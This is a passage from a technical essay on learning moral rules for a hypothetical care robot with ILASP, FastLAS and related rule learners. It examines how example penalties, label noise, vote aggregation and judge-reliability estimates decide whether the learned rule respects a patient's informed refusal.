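The other nine judgments of this kind also need one of the same four rules, so propagation attaches the constraint to all ten. Each judgment carries a penalty of 2, so a hypothesis that contains none of the four rules now incurs a penalty of 20. The table shows one possible complete run.

| Round | Hypothesis | Provisional score | Newly found miss | New constraint | Judgments it applies to |
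|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 0 | "notify" on serious harm | Include a rule that applies to serious harm alone | 10 |
| 2 | `notify.` | 1 | "do not notify" on no harm | Include no rule that applies to an empty record | 10 |
| 3 | H1 | 2 | "do not notify" on an informed refusal | Include no rule that applies when both facts hold | 4 |
| 4 | H2 | 3 | "notify" on an informed refusal | Include a rule that applies when both facts hold | 3 |
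| 5 | H2 | 9 | none | | |

The constraints from rounds 3 and 4 contradict each other, so every hypothesis must break one of them. Breaking the round 3 constraint adds a penalty of 8, and breaking the round 4 constraint adds 6. In round 5, H2 breaks the round 4 constraint and reaches its true score of 9, while H1 has a score of 10.

The loop can stop there because a provisional score is never higher than the true score. It includes only real misses and leaves out any that ILASP has not found yet. Every rival has a provisional score of at least 9, so its true score must also be at least 9.

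Noise makes this kind of search harder because a single missed example no longer rules out a hypothesis. When every label is binding, one example of each kind is enough to make the learner account for that kind. When examples have small penalties, the learner can often do best by accepting the penalty for a newly found miss. Law's thesis shows the effect on ILASP2i, an earlier version without coverage constraints. On the task with 50 examples against 48, ILASP2i would alternate between the empty hypothesis and the one-word fact, adding one example each time, until it had collected 97 of the 98. The same strategy had made ILASP2i up to a hundred times faster than its predecessor, ILASP2, on noise-free tasks with 500 examples. With many noisy examples, Law and colleagues report in their overview of the system, it is often slower than ILASP2. Propagation removes much of the problem because finding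 one miss makes the learner immediately weigh the combined penalty of all similar examples.

ILASP3 and ILASP4 differ in how they analyse conflicts. ILASP3 computes a constraint that a hypothesis meets if and only if it covers the example. It never has to analyse an example twice, but the constraint can become extremely long when cases have many possible answer sets. ILASP4 computes a shorter condition that is necessary but may not be sufficient. Suppose the robot could also learn an intermediate idea, and the only permitted rules were `notify.`, `notify :- danger.` and `danger :- serious_harm.` ILASP4 might require only that a hypothesis include at least one of the two rules that conclude `notify`. A hypothesis with `notify :- danger.` alone meets this condition but does not conclude `notify`, because nothing establishes `danger`. ILASP4 would then have to analyse the same example again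 in a later round.

The extra rounds usually save more time than they take. On one noise-free benchmark about graphs, Law found that ILASP3 took about 20 times as long as ILASP2i, while one variant of ILASP4 was slightly faster than ILASP2i. The robot's cases have one answer set each, so ILASP3 and ILASP4 would compute the same constraints for them.

### What an optimal score guarantees

Law proves that the loop always ends if the task is finite and there is enough time and memory. It returns an optimal solution if the task has any solution, and `UNSATISFIABLE` if it has none. Many other rule learners lack this guarantee. Some stop at the first hypothesis that misses no more than a set number of examples, and the user has to guess that number in advance. With a limit of two misses, such a learner would find no hypothesis for the robot. With three it would find H2, and with four it might stop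 at H1.

ILASP needs no advance estimate of how noisy the data are, which Law's thesis presents as an advantage. But the user still has to choose the penalties, and so decide how much weight to give a contrary judgment. In the robot's data, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 breaks a tie in favor of the exception.

The guarantee covers only the score. Several hypotheses can share the best score, as the tie at penalty 1 shows, and the score does not identify the mislabelled judgments. H2 leaves group 1's three verdicts uncovered because they are fewer. With two more "notify" verdicts, group 2's verdicts would be uncovered instead, although nobody's reasons would have changed. If the records omit a relevant fact, the optimal hypothesis is only the best one that can be written without that fact.

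For tasks without variables, Law and colleagues show that allowing noise leaves two basic problems in the same complexity classes as before. The first is checking whether a given hypothesis is a solution (DP-complete). This takes two queries of a kind that ASP solvers routinely handle, one about whether suitable answer sets exist and one about whether unsuitable ones do. The second is deciding whether any solution exists (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), which is harder because it adds a search over hypotheses to the check. Law's thesis shows that confirming a hypothesis is optimal, meaning that no better solution exists, also stays in its class (Π₂ᵖ-complete).

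These complexity results offer limited reassurance. The first two hold because a finite penalty cannot make a score infinite, so the proof can ignore every example with a finite penalty. If all penalties are finite, every hypothesis counts as a solution, including the empty one. The result on optimal hypotheses is more informative, but complexity classes describe how worst-case difficulty grows with the size of the task, and a noisy task can still take far longer in practice than a clean one of the same size.

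### Replacing length with another measure

The user cannot change how ILASP measures the length of a hypothesis. Penalties are whole numbers of at least 1, so if all the judgments have the same penalty, a margin of two votes is always enough for ILASP to add a one-condition exception. In *FastLAS*, Law, Russo and colleagues present a related system that lets the user decide how to score a rule. They did this because short rules tend to be very general, which is dangerous in some fields. A short rule about computer files, for example, may give too many people access. Where access is urgent, though, wrongly refusing it may be the worse mistake.

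A FastLAS user writes the costs as a small logic program that inspects a rule's head and conditions. Two lines reproduce the usual measure of length:

`#bias("penalty(1, head) :- in_head(X).").`

`#bias("penalty(1, body(X)) :- in_body(X).").`

Here "penalty" means the amount a rule adds to a hypothesis's score, not the amount added for an uncovered example. D'Asaro (2026) warns in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* that without such lines no rule adds to the score, and the user cannot rely on getting a particular hypothesis among those that cover the examples.

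For the robot, the designers could add 2 to the score of any rule that notifies a doctor without checking for an informed refusal. At penalty 1, H1 would then score 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and H2 would still score 6. H2 would win whenever p(k − m) > −1, so at penalty 1 an even split between the judges would favor the patient. A majority of one for "notify" would produce a tie, and a majority of two would make H1 win. The designers would be taking a side before counting any judgments, but in a line that others can read and dispute. With ILASP, the choice of words for the facts can have the same effect without anyone noticing.

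Even with custom costs, the score does not reflect the extent of disagreement. If each head and condition cost 5 points, an exception would need a margin of six at penalty 1. Four unanimous judgments would then be too few to justify it, while a split of 506 to 500 would be enough, given enough plain cases to support the basic rule. The cost program uses only the rule, and FastLAS always adds up the penalties of uncovered examples. A user therefore cannot set it to minimise the share of uncovered judgments in the worse-served group.

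FastLAS also avoids writing out the full list of permitted rules. It uses the examples to build a much smaller list that is sure to contain an optimal solution. In exchange, the original version handles only a restricted class of tasks, which includes the robot's. In these tasks, the learned rules define the words that appear in the verdicts, do not refer back to themselves and give each case exactly one answer set.

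### Judgments that no hypothesis may leave uncovered

D'Asaro tests FastLAS on the smallest possible conflict, two examples that share a context. The first requires the conclusion `p` and must be covered because it has no stated penalty. The second rules out `p` and has a penalty of 1. FastLAS learns the fact `p.` with a score of 2, one point for the rule and one for the uncovered example. A thousand copies of the second example would raise the score to 1,001 but wouldn't change the rule.

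Few recorded verdicts should carry an infinite penalty. A judge may have entered a verdict by mistake, and even a verdict she has confirmed applies to every patient with the same record, including patients whose circumstances she never considered. Unanimous agreement doesn't justify an infinite penalty either. At a penalty of 2 per verdict, a hypothesis that misses the ten verdicts on plain serious harm already incurs 20 in penalties, more than twice the best available score, so an infinite penalty would only add the risk of making an encoding mistake permanent.

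A better candidate is a verdict that records a requirement rather than an opinion. If the law forbids the robot to disclose a certain kind of refusal, contrary votes are not evidence that disclosure is allowed. A binding example excludes every hypothesis under which the robot would disclose the refusal in that case. The designers would do better to write a duty to notify into the background knowledge, where it covers every case it should and readers can see it. This works less well for a prohibition, because an ordinary background rule cannot cancel a conclusion that a learned rule supports.

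Some moral theories hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Someone who accepts such a theory has more reason to write the prohibition directly as a rule than to give an example an infinite penalty. The penalty applies only to the judgment about that one case, so ILASP would still have to infer the general principle.

A designer might give a verdict a large penalty because she is confident in it or because a mistake in such a case could kill someone. The score has only one number for both, so the two reasons are easy to confuse. Law mentions that penalties could represent confidence but does not pursue the idea, noting that someone would first have to define confidence in an example. Estimates of how often judges err could help define it, but they would not show how much harm a wrong rule would do.

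When two binding judgments conflict, no hypothesis has a finite score. If the designers make one "notify" verdict and one "do not notify" verdict on informed refusals binding, ILASP returns `UNSATISFIABLE`, just as it would if all 27 judgments were binding. D'Asaro points out that FastLAS gives the same output when the permitted rules are too restrictive, so the designers cannot tell from the output alone what went wrong.

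With a large finite penalty, ILASP can still return a hypothesis. Suppose the two special verdicts have a penalty of 100 each and the other 25 judgments a penalty of 2 each. All nine permitted rules together have a length of 21, and the ordinary penalties add up to 50, so a hypothesis can score 100 or more only if it misses a special verdict. H1 now scores 2 + 100 + 6 = 108 and H2 scores 3 + 100 + 4 = 107. ILASP returns H2, and the designers can tell from the high score that there is a conflict. If they overlook it, the ordinary judgments will have decided between two verdicts that they were not supposed to override. If a robot will act on the result, it may be safer to let the learning fail until the people who set the two requirements have decided which one takes priority.

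## How much mislabelling rule learners tolerate

ILASP's score does not show which labels are mistaken, so researchers usually test its tolerance for noise with a rule they already know. They use the rule to label a set of cases, deliberately corrupt some of the labels and check whether the learner still finds the rule. In 2018, Law and colleagues ran a series of such tests on ILASP3, along with several on data from people.

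### Labels flipped at random

Law and colleagues' first task was to learn what makes a graph Hamiltonian. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and it is Hamiltonian if a loop along the links can visit every point exactly once. The definition takes five rules, including a choice rule that picks the links for the loop, so it is much harder to learn than anything the care robot needs. They generated between 20 and 200 random graphs of up to four points, half of them Hamiltonian, and mislabelled 5, 10 or 20% of them. They tested each learned definition on 1,000 new graphs and repeated every experiment 50 times. Average accuracy reached well over 90% even with 20% of the labels wrong, although noisier data sets needed more examples to reach that level.

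The second task was to learn a traveller's preferences, such as avoiding walks through areas with a high crime rating. Each example compared two journeys and recorded either that the first was better or that they were equally good. A corrupted example reversed the preference or recorded a difference where there was none. With 20% of the examples corrupted, accuracy averaged over 90%, nearly the same as with 5% corrupted.

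Law and colleagues were wary of this result, because if accuracy stays high however bad the labels are, the list of permitted rules may be so narrow that the learner cannot go wrong. So they raised the noise to 40%, and accuracy fell to just under 80%. This drop shows that the labels did affect what ILASP3 learned, but any figure for noise tolerance still depends partly on which rules the user has permitted.

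Rule learners tolerate random label flips fairly easily because wrong labels seldom outnumber right ones on any one kind of case. The table gives the chance that they do when each label is wrong independently of the others.

| Judgments of one kind of case | 20% chance of a wrong label | 40% chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2% |

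More judgments help a great deal, provided that the errors really are independent and less common than correct labels.

### When most labels are wrong

Law and colleagues also wanted to answer Evans and Grefenstette's claim that ILP systems cannot learn the intended rule if any example is mislabelled. Evans and Grefenstette had tested their own system, δILP, which is based on neural networks, on small logical tasks with 0 to 90% of the labels swapped. Law and colleagues ran ILASP3 on five of the same data sets.

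Many of these datasets had far more examples of one label than of the other, so Law and colleagues set the penalty for misclassifying an example at 100 times the other label's share of the data. With 20 positive and 80 negative examples, the penalty is 80 for each misclassified positive and 20 for each misclassified negative. Misclassifying a tenth of the positives therefore adds the same total penalty as misclassifying a tenth of the negatives. The factor of 100 also makes a hypothesis's length almost irrelevant compared with its errors.

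With up to 40% noise, ILASP3 and δILP made similar errors on most tasks, which is enough to refute the claim. Above 50%, ILASP3 got nearly everything wrong on some tasks. One of these was learning when an item is a member of a list, where δILP's error stayed below 20% even with 90% of the labels swapped.

When most labels were wrong, ILASP3 often did worse than δILP, but Law and colleagues argue that it behaved correctly because such data describe the opposite concept. On the "less than" task, ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to", which fit most of the labels. Law and colleagues suspect that δILP often did better only because it could not express the opposite concept. For example, the opposite of "member" requires negation as failure, which δILP lacks. This explanation does not cover every task, since the opposite of "less than" can be expressed without negation.

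The same thing would happen to the robot if, among the 20 undisputed judgments, eight of the ten on each kind of case were reversed. The best hypothesis would then be `notify :- not serious_harm.`, under which the robot calls a doctor only when nothing is seriously wrong. At a penalty of 2, it would score 2 + 8 = 10, against 2 + 32 = 34 for the original rule. The score does not distinguish a data set with 80% of its labels wrong from one with 20% wrong about the opposite rule. The experimenters know which they have because they wrote the rule. People who collect moral judgments don't have a known correct rule to check against, and if most of their judges share a mistake, a noise-tolerant learner will learn it reliably.

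### Rare patterns that look like noise

A learner can also go wrong when every label is correct. The CAVIAR data set records people's positions and directions from video, and human annotators have marked which of them are meeting. The task is to learn when a meeting starts and ends. There are 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, but the set of people meeting changes in only 22 of them. A hypothesis that the set never changes is therefore right for 99.9% of the pairs.

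With a penalty of 1 for each error, rules that caught all 22 changes would avoid at most 22 penalty points. They would also add a point for every head and condition, and for every false alarm in the thousands of uneventful moments. Law and colleagues expected ILASP3 to return the empty hypothesis in this case but did not test it. They gave each of the 22 changes a penalty of 100 instead.

With that adjustment, 83% of ILASP3's positive predictions were correct, and it found 85% of the true cases. OLED, a system built for this kind of task that revises its rules one example at a time, found 95% of the true cases, but only 68% of its positive predictions were correct. ILASP3 took 576 seconds on average, and OLED took 107.

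Law and colleagues could raise the penalty because they knew what the 22 moments were. A designer who finds 22 odd verdicts among thousands of moral judgments doesn't know whether they are mistakes or a valid but rare exception.

The robot's informed refusals are fairly safe from being treated as noise, because one recorded fact picks them out exactly. This would change if the form recorded only `refusal`, and the data held 30 confused refusals that judges wanted reported and four informed ones that they did not. An exception for all refusals would gain four judgments and lose 30, so ILASP would treat the four as noise. If the designers raised the penalty on those four to 100 each, ignoring them would add 400 penalty points, while the exception would add only 60. ILASP would then learn the exception, and the robot would stop reporting the confused patients' refusals too. Even with the higher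 penalty, the robot would lack the fact it needs to tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

ILASP3 takes longer to run because it guarantees the best score, and another experiment by Law and colleagues suggests that the guarantee is worth the extra time. They compared ILASP3 with Inspire, which uses the same score but finds only an approximate answer, on the task of splitting sentences into phrases. ILASP3 did better on all ten data sets, by 1 to 9 points on a 100-point scale that combines false alarms and misses, even against the best of Inspire's several settings.

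### Unreliable facts and reliable outcomes

The problem of rare patterns also arises in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), which uses ILASP to learn reward machines. These are diagrams of the stages of a task, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. A software agent tries the task many times and records the events its sensors detect on each attempt. ILASP has to find a machine that accepts the successful attempts and no others.

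The sensors make mistakes, so each record comes with probabilities. Parac and colleagues draw ten definite versions of every record according to those probabilities. They merge identical versions into one example and raise the penalty for ignoring it in proportion to the number merged. Event histories that are more likely given the sensor data therefore carry higher penalties, and the penalty measures confidence in the example.

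In one set of tests, the sensor for the first event the agent needed was right 80, 90 or 100% of the time. On the two simpler office tasks, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect handwritten machine. An older ILASP-based method that has to cover every record also did well with perfect sensors, but did substantially worse when the sensors made errors. This is direct evidence that finite penalties help.

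When every sensor was 80% reliable, agents coped with sequences of up to three places to visit, did worse with four and failed badly with five. If each reading has an 80% chance of being right, three readings are all right 51% of the time and five only 33%. The record of a moral case has the same weakness, since every extra fact is another chance of an error. Noise also slows learning. On the task of visiting four places in order, ILASP took up 0.2% of the training time with perfect sensors and 27% with the sensor at 80%.

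A rare but genuine record gets a low penalty, as a misreading does. Parac and colleagues counter this by generating extra examples from the last machine ILASP learned, to preserve routes the agent now seldom takes. On a task with four coloured balls and 80% reliable sensors, this made learning much faster.

Parac and colleagues also describe a case in which ILASP discards a genuine pattern even though the data contain no noise. An agent can succeed by reaching either A or B. The penalties for ignoring examples must add up to 10, and a second route in the machine adds 6 to the total that ILASP minimises. After one success at each place, both examples have a penalty of 5, so ILASP ignores B rather than add a route to it. After another success at B, B's penalty rises to about 7 and A's falls to about 3, so ILASP learns the route to B and drops the one to A. More successes at A make it swap back.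 They think endless swapping is unlikely in practice because the number of new records needed for a swap grows exponentially. Still, two sound moral exceptions could compete in the same way if neither had enough judgments to outweigh what its own rule adds to the total.

However, the fixed total has the advantage of making it harder for a nearly even split over a contested judgment to decide the rule. Suppose the robot's designers merged identical judgments and shared out 100 points in proportion to their numbers. (This example omits Parac and colleagues' balancing of the different outcomes.) The four penalties would be 37, 37, 15 and 11. The plain rule about serious harm, H1, would score 2 + 15 = 17, and H2, which adds the exception for informed refusals, would score 3 + 11 = 14. Now suppose there were 1,000 judgments of each undisputed kind and a split of 400 to 399 on informed refusals.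 The penalties would round to 36, 36, 14 and 14, and H1 would have the lower score, 16 to H2's 17. With a penalty of 2 on every judgment, ILASP would learn the exception in both cases.

These results only partly carry over to moral judgments. Parac and colleagues assume that the outcome of every attempt is certain, for instance because a human supervisor can tell whether the agent succeeded. Their agent is uncertain about the facts, whereas the robot's designers may trust the recorded facts but doubt the moral verdicts used as labels.

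### Other ways to price an error

Like ILASP, MaxSynth (Hocquette et al., 2024) trades a hypothesis's length against its errors. It uses minimum description length, the principle that the best hypothesis allows the shortest description of the data. Its score adds the number of heads and conditions in a hypothesis to the number of examples the hypothesis gets wrong. This is ILASP's score with a penalty of 1 on every example, so the robot's two main hypotheses would tie at 6 again. Before using MaxSynth, the designers would have to supply a word for the absence of an informed refusal, because the rules in this kind of program cannot contain "not".

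Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, measure the whole trade-off in bits. Imagine sending the examples to somebody who knows which cases are possible, but not which ones the judges saw or what they decided. The message first states the hypothesis h and then uses it to encode the examples E:

C(h, E) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

The first term penalises a hypothesis more if its rules seemed improbable beforehand, and the second penalises it more if it predicts the examples badly.

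Under this score, the penalty for a wrong prediction shrinks as errors become more common. If θ is the probability that a prediction is right, a wrong prediction adds log₂(θ / (1 − θ)) bits more than a right one. The difference is 6.6 bits when 99% of predictions are right, 2 bits at 80%, and only 0.3 bits at 55%. One more contrary judgment therefore has little effect on the score when the data set already contains many errors.

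For the robot, estimating θ directly from the data gives about 13.4 bits for the verdicts under H1 and 11.4 under H2. The exception saves 2 bits, but naming one extra condition out of four equally common ones also takes 2 bits, so the two hypotheses are nearly equal in length, leaving aside the other parts of the message. The method uses one θ for all the cases in which a rule applies and another for the rest. H1 applies to 17 of the judgments and gets four of them wrong, an average error rate of 24%, but all four errors are among the seven informed refusals.

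Sharma and colleagues compared their score with MaxSynth's on 30 data sets. For each task, they generated 10,000 random programs and took the one each score ranked highest. They found no significant difference with 10 to 50% noise, or on real data about Alzheimer's drugs, but this does not show whether both scores performed well or badly. The noise percentages also overstate the share of wrong labels, because Sharma and colleagues gave random labels to the stated share of examples. If both labels were equally likely, about half of these examples were still labelled correctly by chance, so "50% noise" means about 25% wrong labels. In Law and colleagues' tests, 20% noise meant that 20% of the labels were wrong.

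The message-length score might do better with different settings. It needs a prior, which is the user's estimate of how many errors to expect. For noisy tasks, Sharma and colleagues used a prior of about one error in 5,000 predictions, which they suspect was too optimistic.

The new score was clearly better on small or lopsided data sets, which are common in machine ethics. It gave more accurate programs at all eight training sizes, from one example to 500, and the largest gain was 6.8 percentage points with a single example. It was also significantly better in 11 of 12 tests that varied the mix of positive and negative examples. Suppose the robot's designers had collected only the ten "notify" verdicts on serious harm. ILASP would return `notify.` because it is the shortest hypothesis and makes no errors. The message-length score discourages such a broad rule, because the message must also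 identify the judged cases among all those the rule covers. This score makes the search harder, so Sharma and colleagues' practical learner approximates it and does not guarantee the best hypothesis.

Other researchers have changed the search as well as the score. Popper, a rule learner, tests a hypothesis and uses its failures to rule out many others at once. This is efficient with clean labels, but one wrong label can make it rule out the right answer. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) introduces Noisy Popper, which rules out hypotheses more cautiously. It discards hypotheses that do worse than one it has already tested, and larger ones whose accuracy does not justify their size. Wahlig's experiments suggest that Noisy Popper learns better than Popper from noisy data but takes longer. It also loses Popper's guarantee of an optimal answer. Wahlig lists ILASP among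 the systems that cannot handle noise, but this was already out of date by 2021.

Weights can also express how certain a rule is, rather than tolerance for wrong labels. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn such rules in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*. In one of their examples, the rule that a medicine relieves vomiting has a weight of 0.7. The learned program still has to satisfy all the examples, including their weights. The robot's designers could use such weights to record how sure they are of a rule, but they would have to settle the seven conflicting verdicts before learning began.

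### Where the wrong labels fall

Most of these tests spread the errors at random, so a single noise rate describes the data well, but it describes them badly when the errors cluster. Suppose all seven of the robot's judges would in fact respect an informed refusal, and four of the 27 labels are wrong. The table compares two ways the four errors could be distributed, with a penalty of 2 on each judgment.

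| | Errors spread out | Errors on informed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on no serious harm | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong labels on plain serious harm | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong labels on informed refusals | 1 | 4 |
| Share of all labels that are wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Score of H1 (override refusals) | 2 + 18 = 20 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Score of H2 (respect refusals) | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| ILASP returns | H2 | H1 |

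The noise rate is the same, but in the second case the robot overrides every informed refusal. Four errors among the informed refusals are enough to change the rule, while it would take six to make up a majority of the judgments on plain serious harm.

People's labelling errors probably cluster on hard cases. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, participants were inconsistent mainly on the comparisons that divided the group. An experiment that flips every label with equal probability therefore puts too many errors on easy cases, where the other judgments outweigh them, and too few on hard ones.

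Parac and colleagues also tested one less regular kind of noise by replacing their simulated sensors with trained classifiers that were much better at detecting some events than others. Their agent fell short of its best performance, but an agent with a handwritten machine fell short by nearly as much. This suggests that most of the loss came from acting on bad readings rather than from learning the wrong machine. These errors still came from faulty detection, whereas people who make conflicting moral judgments may defend them.

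In the robot's actual data, H1 leaves four of the 27 judgments (15%) uncovered, which would be a modest amount of noise in any of these experiments. But all four are among the seven judgments on informed refusals, so H1 contradicts the majority (57%) on the only question in dispute. H2 leaves three judgments uncovered, which is 11% of the total and 43% of those on informed refusals. All three are among group 1's 13 judgments, and H2 covers all 14 of group 2's.

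A designer can easily check for such clusters by counting the uncovered judgments for each kind of case. If three wrong labels fell at random among the 27, all three would land on informed refusals about 1% of the time, and on any one kind of case about 9% of the time. With so few judgments, a cluster justifies going back to the judges but doesn't prove that they disagree.

None of these experiments used moral judgments. Law and colleagues tested ILASP3 on people's preferences between cars and between kinds of sushi, but it learned each person's preferences separately, so one person's answers could not conflict with another's. A closer test for moral rules would keep the overall share of contrary labels fixed while moving them from easy cases to contested ones. It would also need to measure accuracy separately for each kind of case and each group of judges, because a learner that always matches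 the larger group's judgments can still have high average accuracy.

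## Turning several judges' votes into labels and penalties

So far, each of the robot's 27 judgments has been a separate example for ILASP. Most machine-learning projects combine the votes first. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which several people label each item and researchers average the labels or take the majority, assuming that each item has a single true label. Combining the votes can change which rule a rule learner selects.

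### Three ways to enter the votes

The robot's designers could enter every judgment separately, enter one majority label for each kind of case, or enter the majority labels weighted by their vote margins. The margin is 10 for both no serious harm and plain serious harm, and 1 for informed refusals. The table gives the scores.

| Hypothesis | Every judgment, penalty 1 | Majority labels, penalty 1 | Majority labels, penalty = margin |
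|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (never notify) | 0 + 13 = 13 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| `notify.` | 1 + 14 = 15 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| H1 (override refusals) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| H2 (respect refusals) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

With plain majority labels, the empty hypothesis wins and the robot never calls a doctor. All ten judgments favoured notifying about plain serious harm, but a single label with a penalty of 1 replaces them, and missing it adds less to the score than a rule of length 2 would. A one-vote majority gets the same penalty as a unanimous vote. Raising the penalty to p gives scores of p for the empty hypothesis, 2 + p for H1 and 3 for H2. H2 wins once p exceeds 3, but H1 can never win because it misses as many labels as the empty hypothesis and is longer.

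The vote margins restore the tie between H1 and H2. Suppose *a* judges give the majority verdict on some kind of case, *b* judges give the other verdict, and each judgment has a penalty of *p*. A hypothesis that ignores who judged must treat all these judgments alike, so it adds *pb* to its score if it sides with the majority and *pa* if it does not. The second amount equals *pb* plus *p*(*a* − *b*), the penalty times the margin. Replacing the separate judgments with margins removes the *pb* that every such hypothesis incurs either way, so all their scores fall by the same amount (3 in the table) and the ranking and gaps stay the same.

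This equivalence fails if a hypothesis can cover both sides of a split, either because the record shows the judge's group or because a choice rule permits both actions. An evenly split case would have a penalty of 0, which ILASP does not accept, so the designers would have to leave it out. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2022) also leaves out pairs of opposing examples with equal weights.

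When scores are based on margins, a high score no longer indicates a large vote that was split almost evenly. The winning score is 3 whether the vote is 400 to 399 or 4 to 3, so the designers should keep the original counts.

### The error rate behind a penalty

ILASP adds penalties to lengths, so the user needs to put both on a common scale, which probability theory can provide. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given the judgments is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was before the judgments were seen) times the probability of getting those judgments if it were correct.

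Suppose that each extra head or condition halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so that the prior is proportional to 2 to the power −|H|. Suppose also that each judgment departs from the correct rule with probability e, independently of the others. If a hypothesis leaves u of the n judgments uncovered, the judgments have probability eᵘ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵘ. Multiplying this by the prior and taking the negative logarithm to base 2 gives

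|H| + u × log₂((1 − e) / e) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every hypothesis. The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one with the lowest ILASP score, provided that the penalty is

p = log₂((1 − e) / e).

Sharma and colleagues' message-length score contains the same expression, but their method estimates the error rate from the data, while here the designers fix it in advance. A penalty of 1 corresponds to an error rate of one third, 2 to one fifth and 3 to one ninth. At a penalty of 2, H2's lead of one point makes it twice as probable as H1. A penalty of 100 would imply fewer than one error in 10³⁰ judgments. Penalties this large therefore make sense for correcting an imbalance in the data, but not as estimates of anyone's reliability.

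Asking people the same question more than once can give a rough value for e. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between labellers, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If this means two answers to the same question differ a quarter of the time, and each is independently wrong with probability e, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.25. That makes e about 15% and the penalty about 2.5. ILASP needs a whole-number penalty, but a FastLAS user could count 2 points for each head or condition and 5 for each uncovered judgment. This estimate leaves out stable errors, such as an exception that a judge overlooks every time.

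The formula depends on four assumptions, and each of them can fail for moral judgments.

The assumption that each added condition halves a rule's prior probability is a convention with no basis in ethics. If each condition divided it by four instead, a penalty of 1 would imply an error rate of one fifth rather than one third.

The formula also treats errors as symmetric, meaning that judges wrongly say "notify" as often as they wrongly say "do not notify". Anxious judges may not. Let α be the chance that a judge says "notify" when the correct verdict is "do not notify", and β the chance of the opposite mistake. The penalties then differ by verdict:

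- for an uncovered "notify", log₂((1 − β) / α)
- for an uncovered "do not notify", log₂((1 − α) / β)

If α is 3/7 and β is 1/7, the penalties are 1 and 2. H1 then scores 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 and H2 scores 3 + 3 × 1 = 6, so the exception wins on the same seven votes.

Using a single value of e also means assuming that judges err equally often on easy and hard cases. If they erred 40% of the time on informed refusals, the right penalty would be about 0.6. With a margin of one vote, that would be too small to justify the extra condition, and the learner would choose H1.

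Independence matters most when the judges belong to groups. If the errors are independent and e is one fifth, a split of four to three makes "do not notify" four times as likely as "notify" to be the correct verdict, ignoring the rules' lengths. But if each group's members share one opinion, the seven votes count as only two pieces of evidence, which cancel out, and H1 wins because it is shorter. Adding ten recruits to group 1 would turn the vote into 13 to four for "notify", and the formula would give odds of about 262,000 to one, even though the recruits would only have repeated an opinion that the designers already had.

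Partial sharing has much the same effect. Survey statisticians often treat n people whose answers have a correlation of r as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. If r is 0.5, group 1's three votes count as 1.5 and group 2's four votes as 1.6. The margin shrinks from 1 to 0.1, so the exception would need a penalty above 10 to win.

### Estimating how reliable each judge is

The designers may suspect that some judges are more careful than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Their application was medical, and the data included ratings by five anaesthetists of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure runs as follows:

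1. Guess the true label of each case, for instance from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each judge departs from them, separately for each true label.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each label is, so that reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The procedure looks for the error rates that make the observed votes most probable. In the notation of Xu and Jurgens's survey, it maximises

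Σᵢ log Σ_z p(z) Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is judge j's verdict on case i, z is a possible true label and aⱼ stands for judge j's error rates. The formula has room for only one true label per case. It also multiplies the judges' probabilities together, which assumes that they err independently once the true label is fixed.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) works through an example in which three doctors read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Three is the smallest number of readers for which the method works without extra assumptions. With three readers, it estimates seven quantities, which are two error rates for each reader and the share of workers with the condition, and the eight possible combinations of readings supply exactly seven independent counts.

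The condition's estimated frequency is 5.4%, and the readers' estimated error rates differ. Reader 1 missed 23.5% of true cases and raised a false alarm in 1.1% of healthy men, while reader 2 missed 35.6% and raised a false alarm in 3.5%. With these rates, the formulas above give reader 1 a penalty of about 6 for a positive reading and 2 for a negative one, and reader 2 penalties of about 4 and 1. A reliability model could set ILASP's penalties for each judge in this way.

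Reader 2 may simply have been worse, but Walter and Irwig also suggest that he may have used different diagnostic criteria, despite attempts to standardise them, or that the other two readers may have tended to make the same mistakes. The three columns of readings fit all three explanations.

### When a principled minority looks unreliable

The same ambiguity is more serious in ethics. Suppose the robot's seven judges all see the same ten cases: three without serious harm, three with plain serious harm and four informed refusals. No judge mislabels a case by accident. On every refusal, the three members of group 1 say "notify" and the four members of group 2 say "do not notify".

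Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority vote, so it takes "do not notify" as the true label for all four refusals. Seven cases now have that label, and each member of group 1 has contradicted it in four of them, an error rate of 57%. Because group 2 appears to have made no errors, the recalculated labels are certain, and the procedure stops. A "notify" verdict from group 1 would receive a penalty of about 0.8, and every verdict from group 2 would receive an infinite penalty.

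The opposite solution, in which group 1 is always right, fits the votes worse by a factor of about 119, but only because it makes four judges unreliable instead of three. If two more people with group 1's outlook joined, the estimates would swap and group 2 would be the unreliable one.

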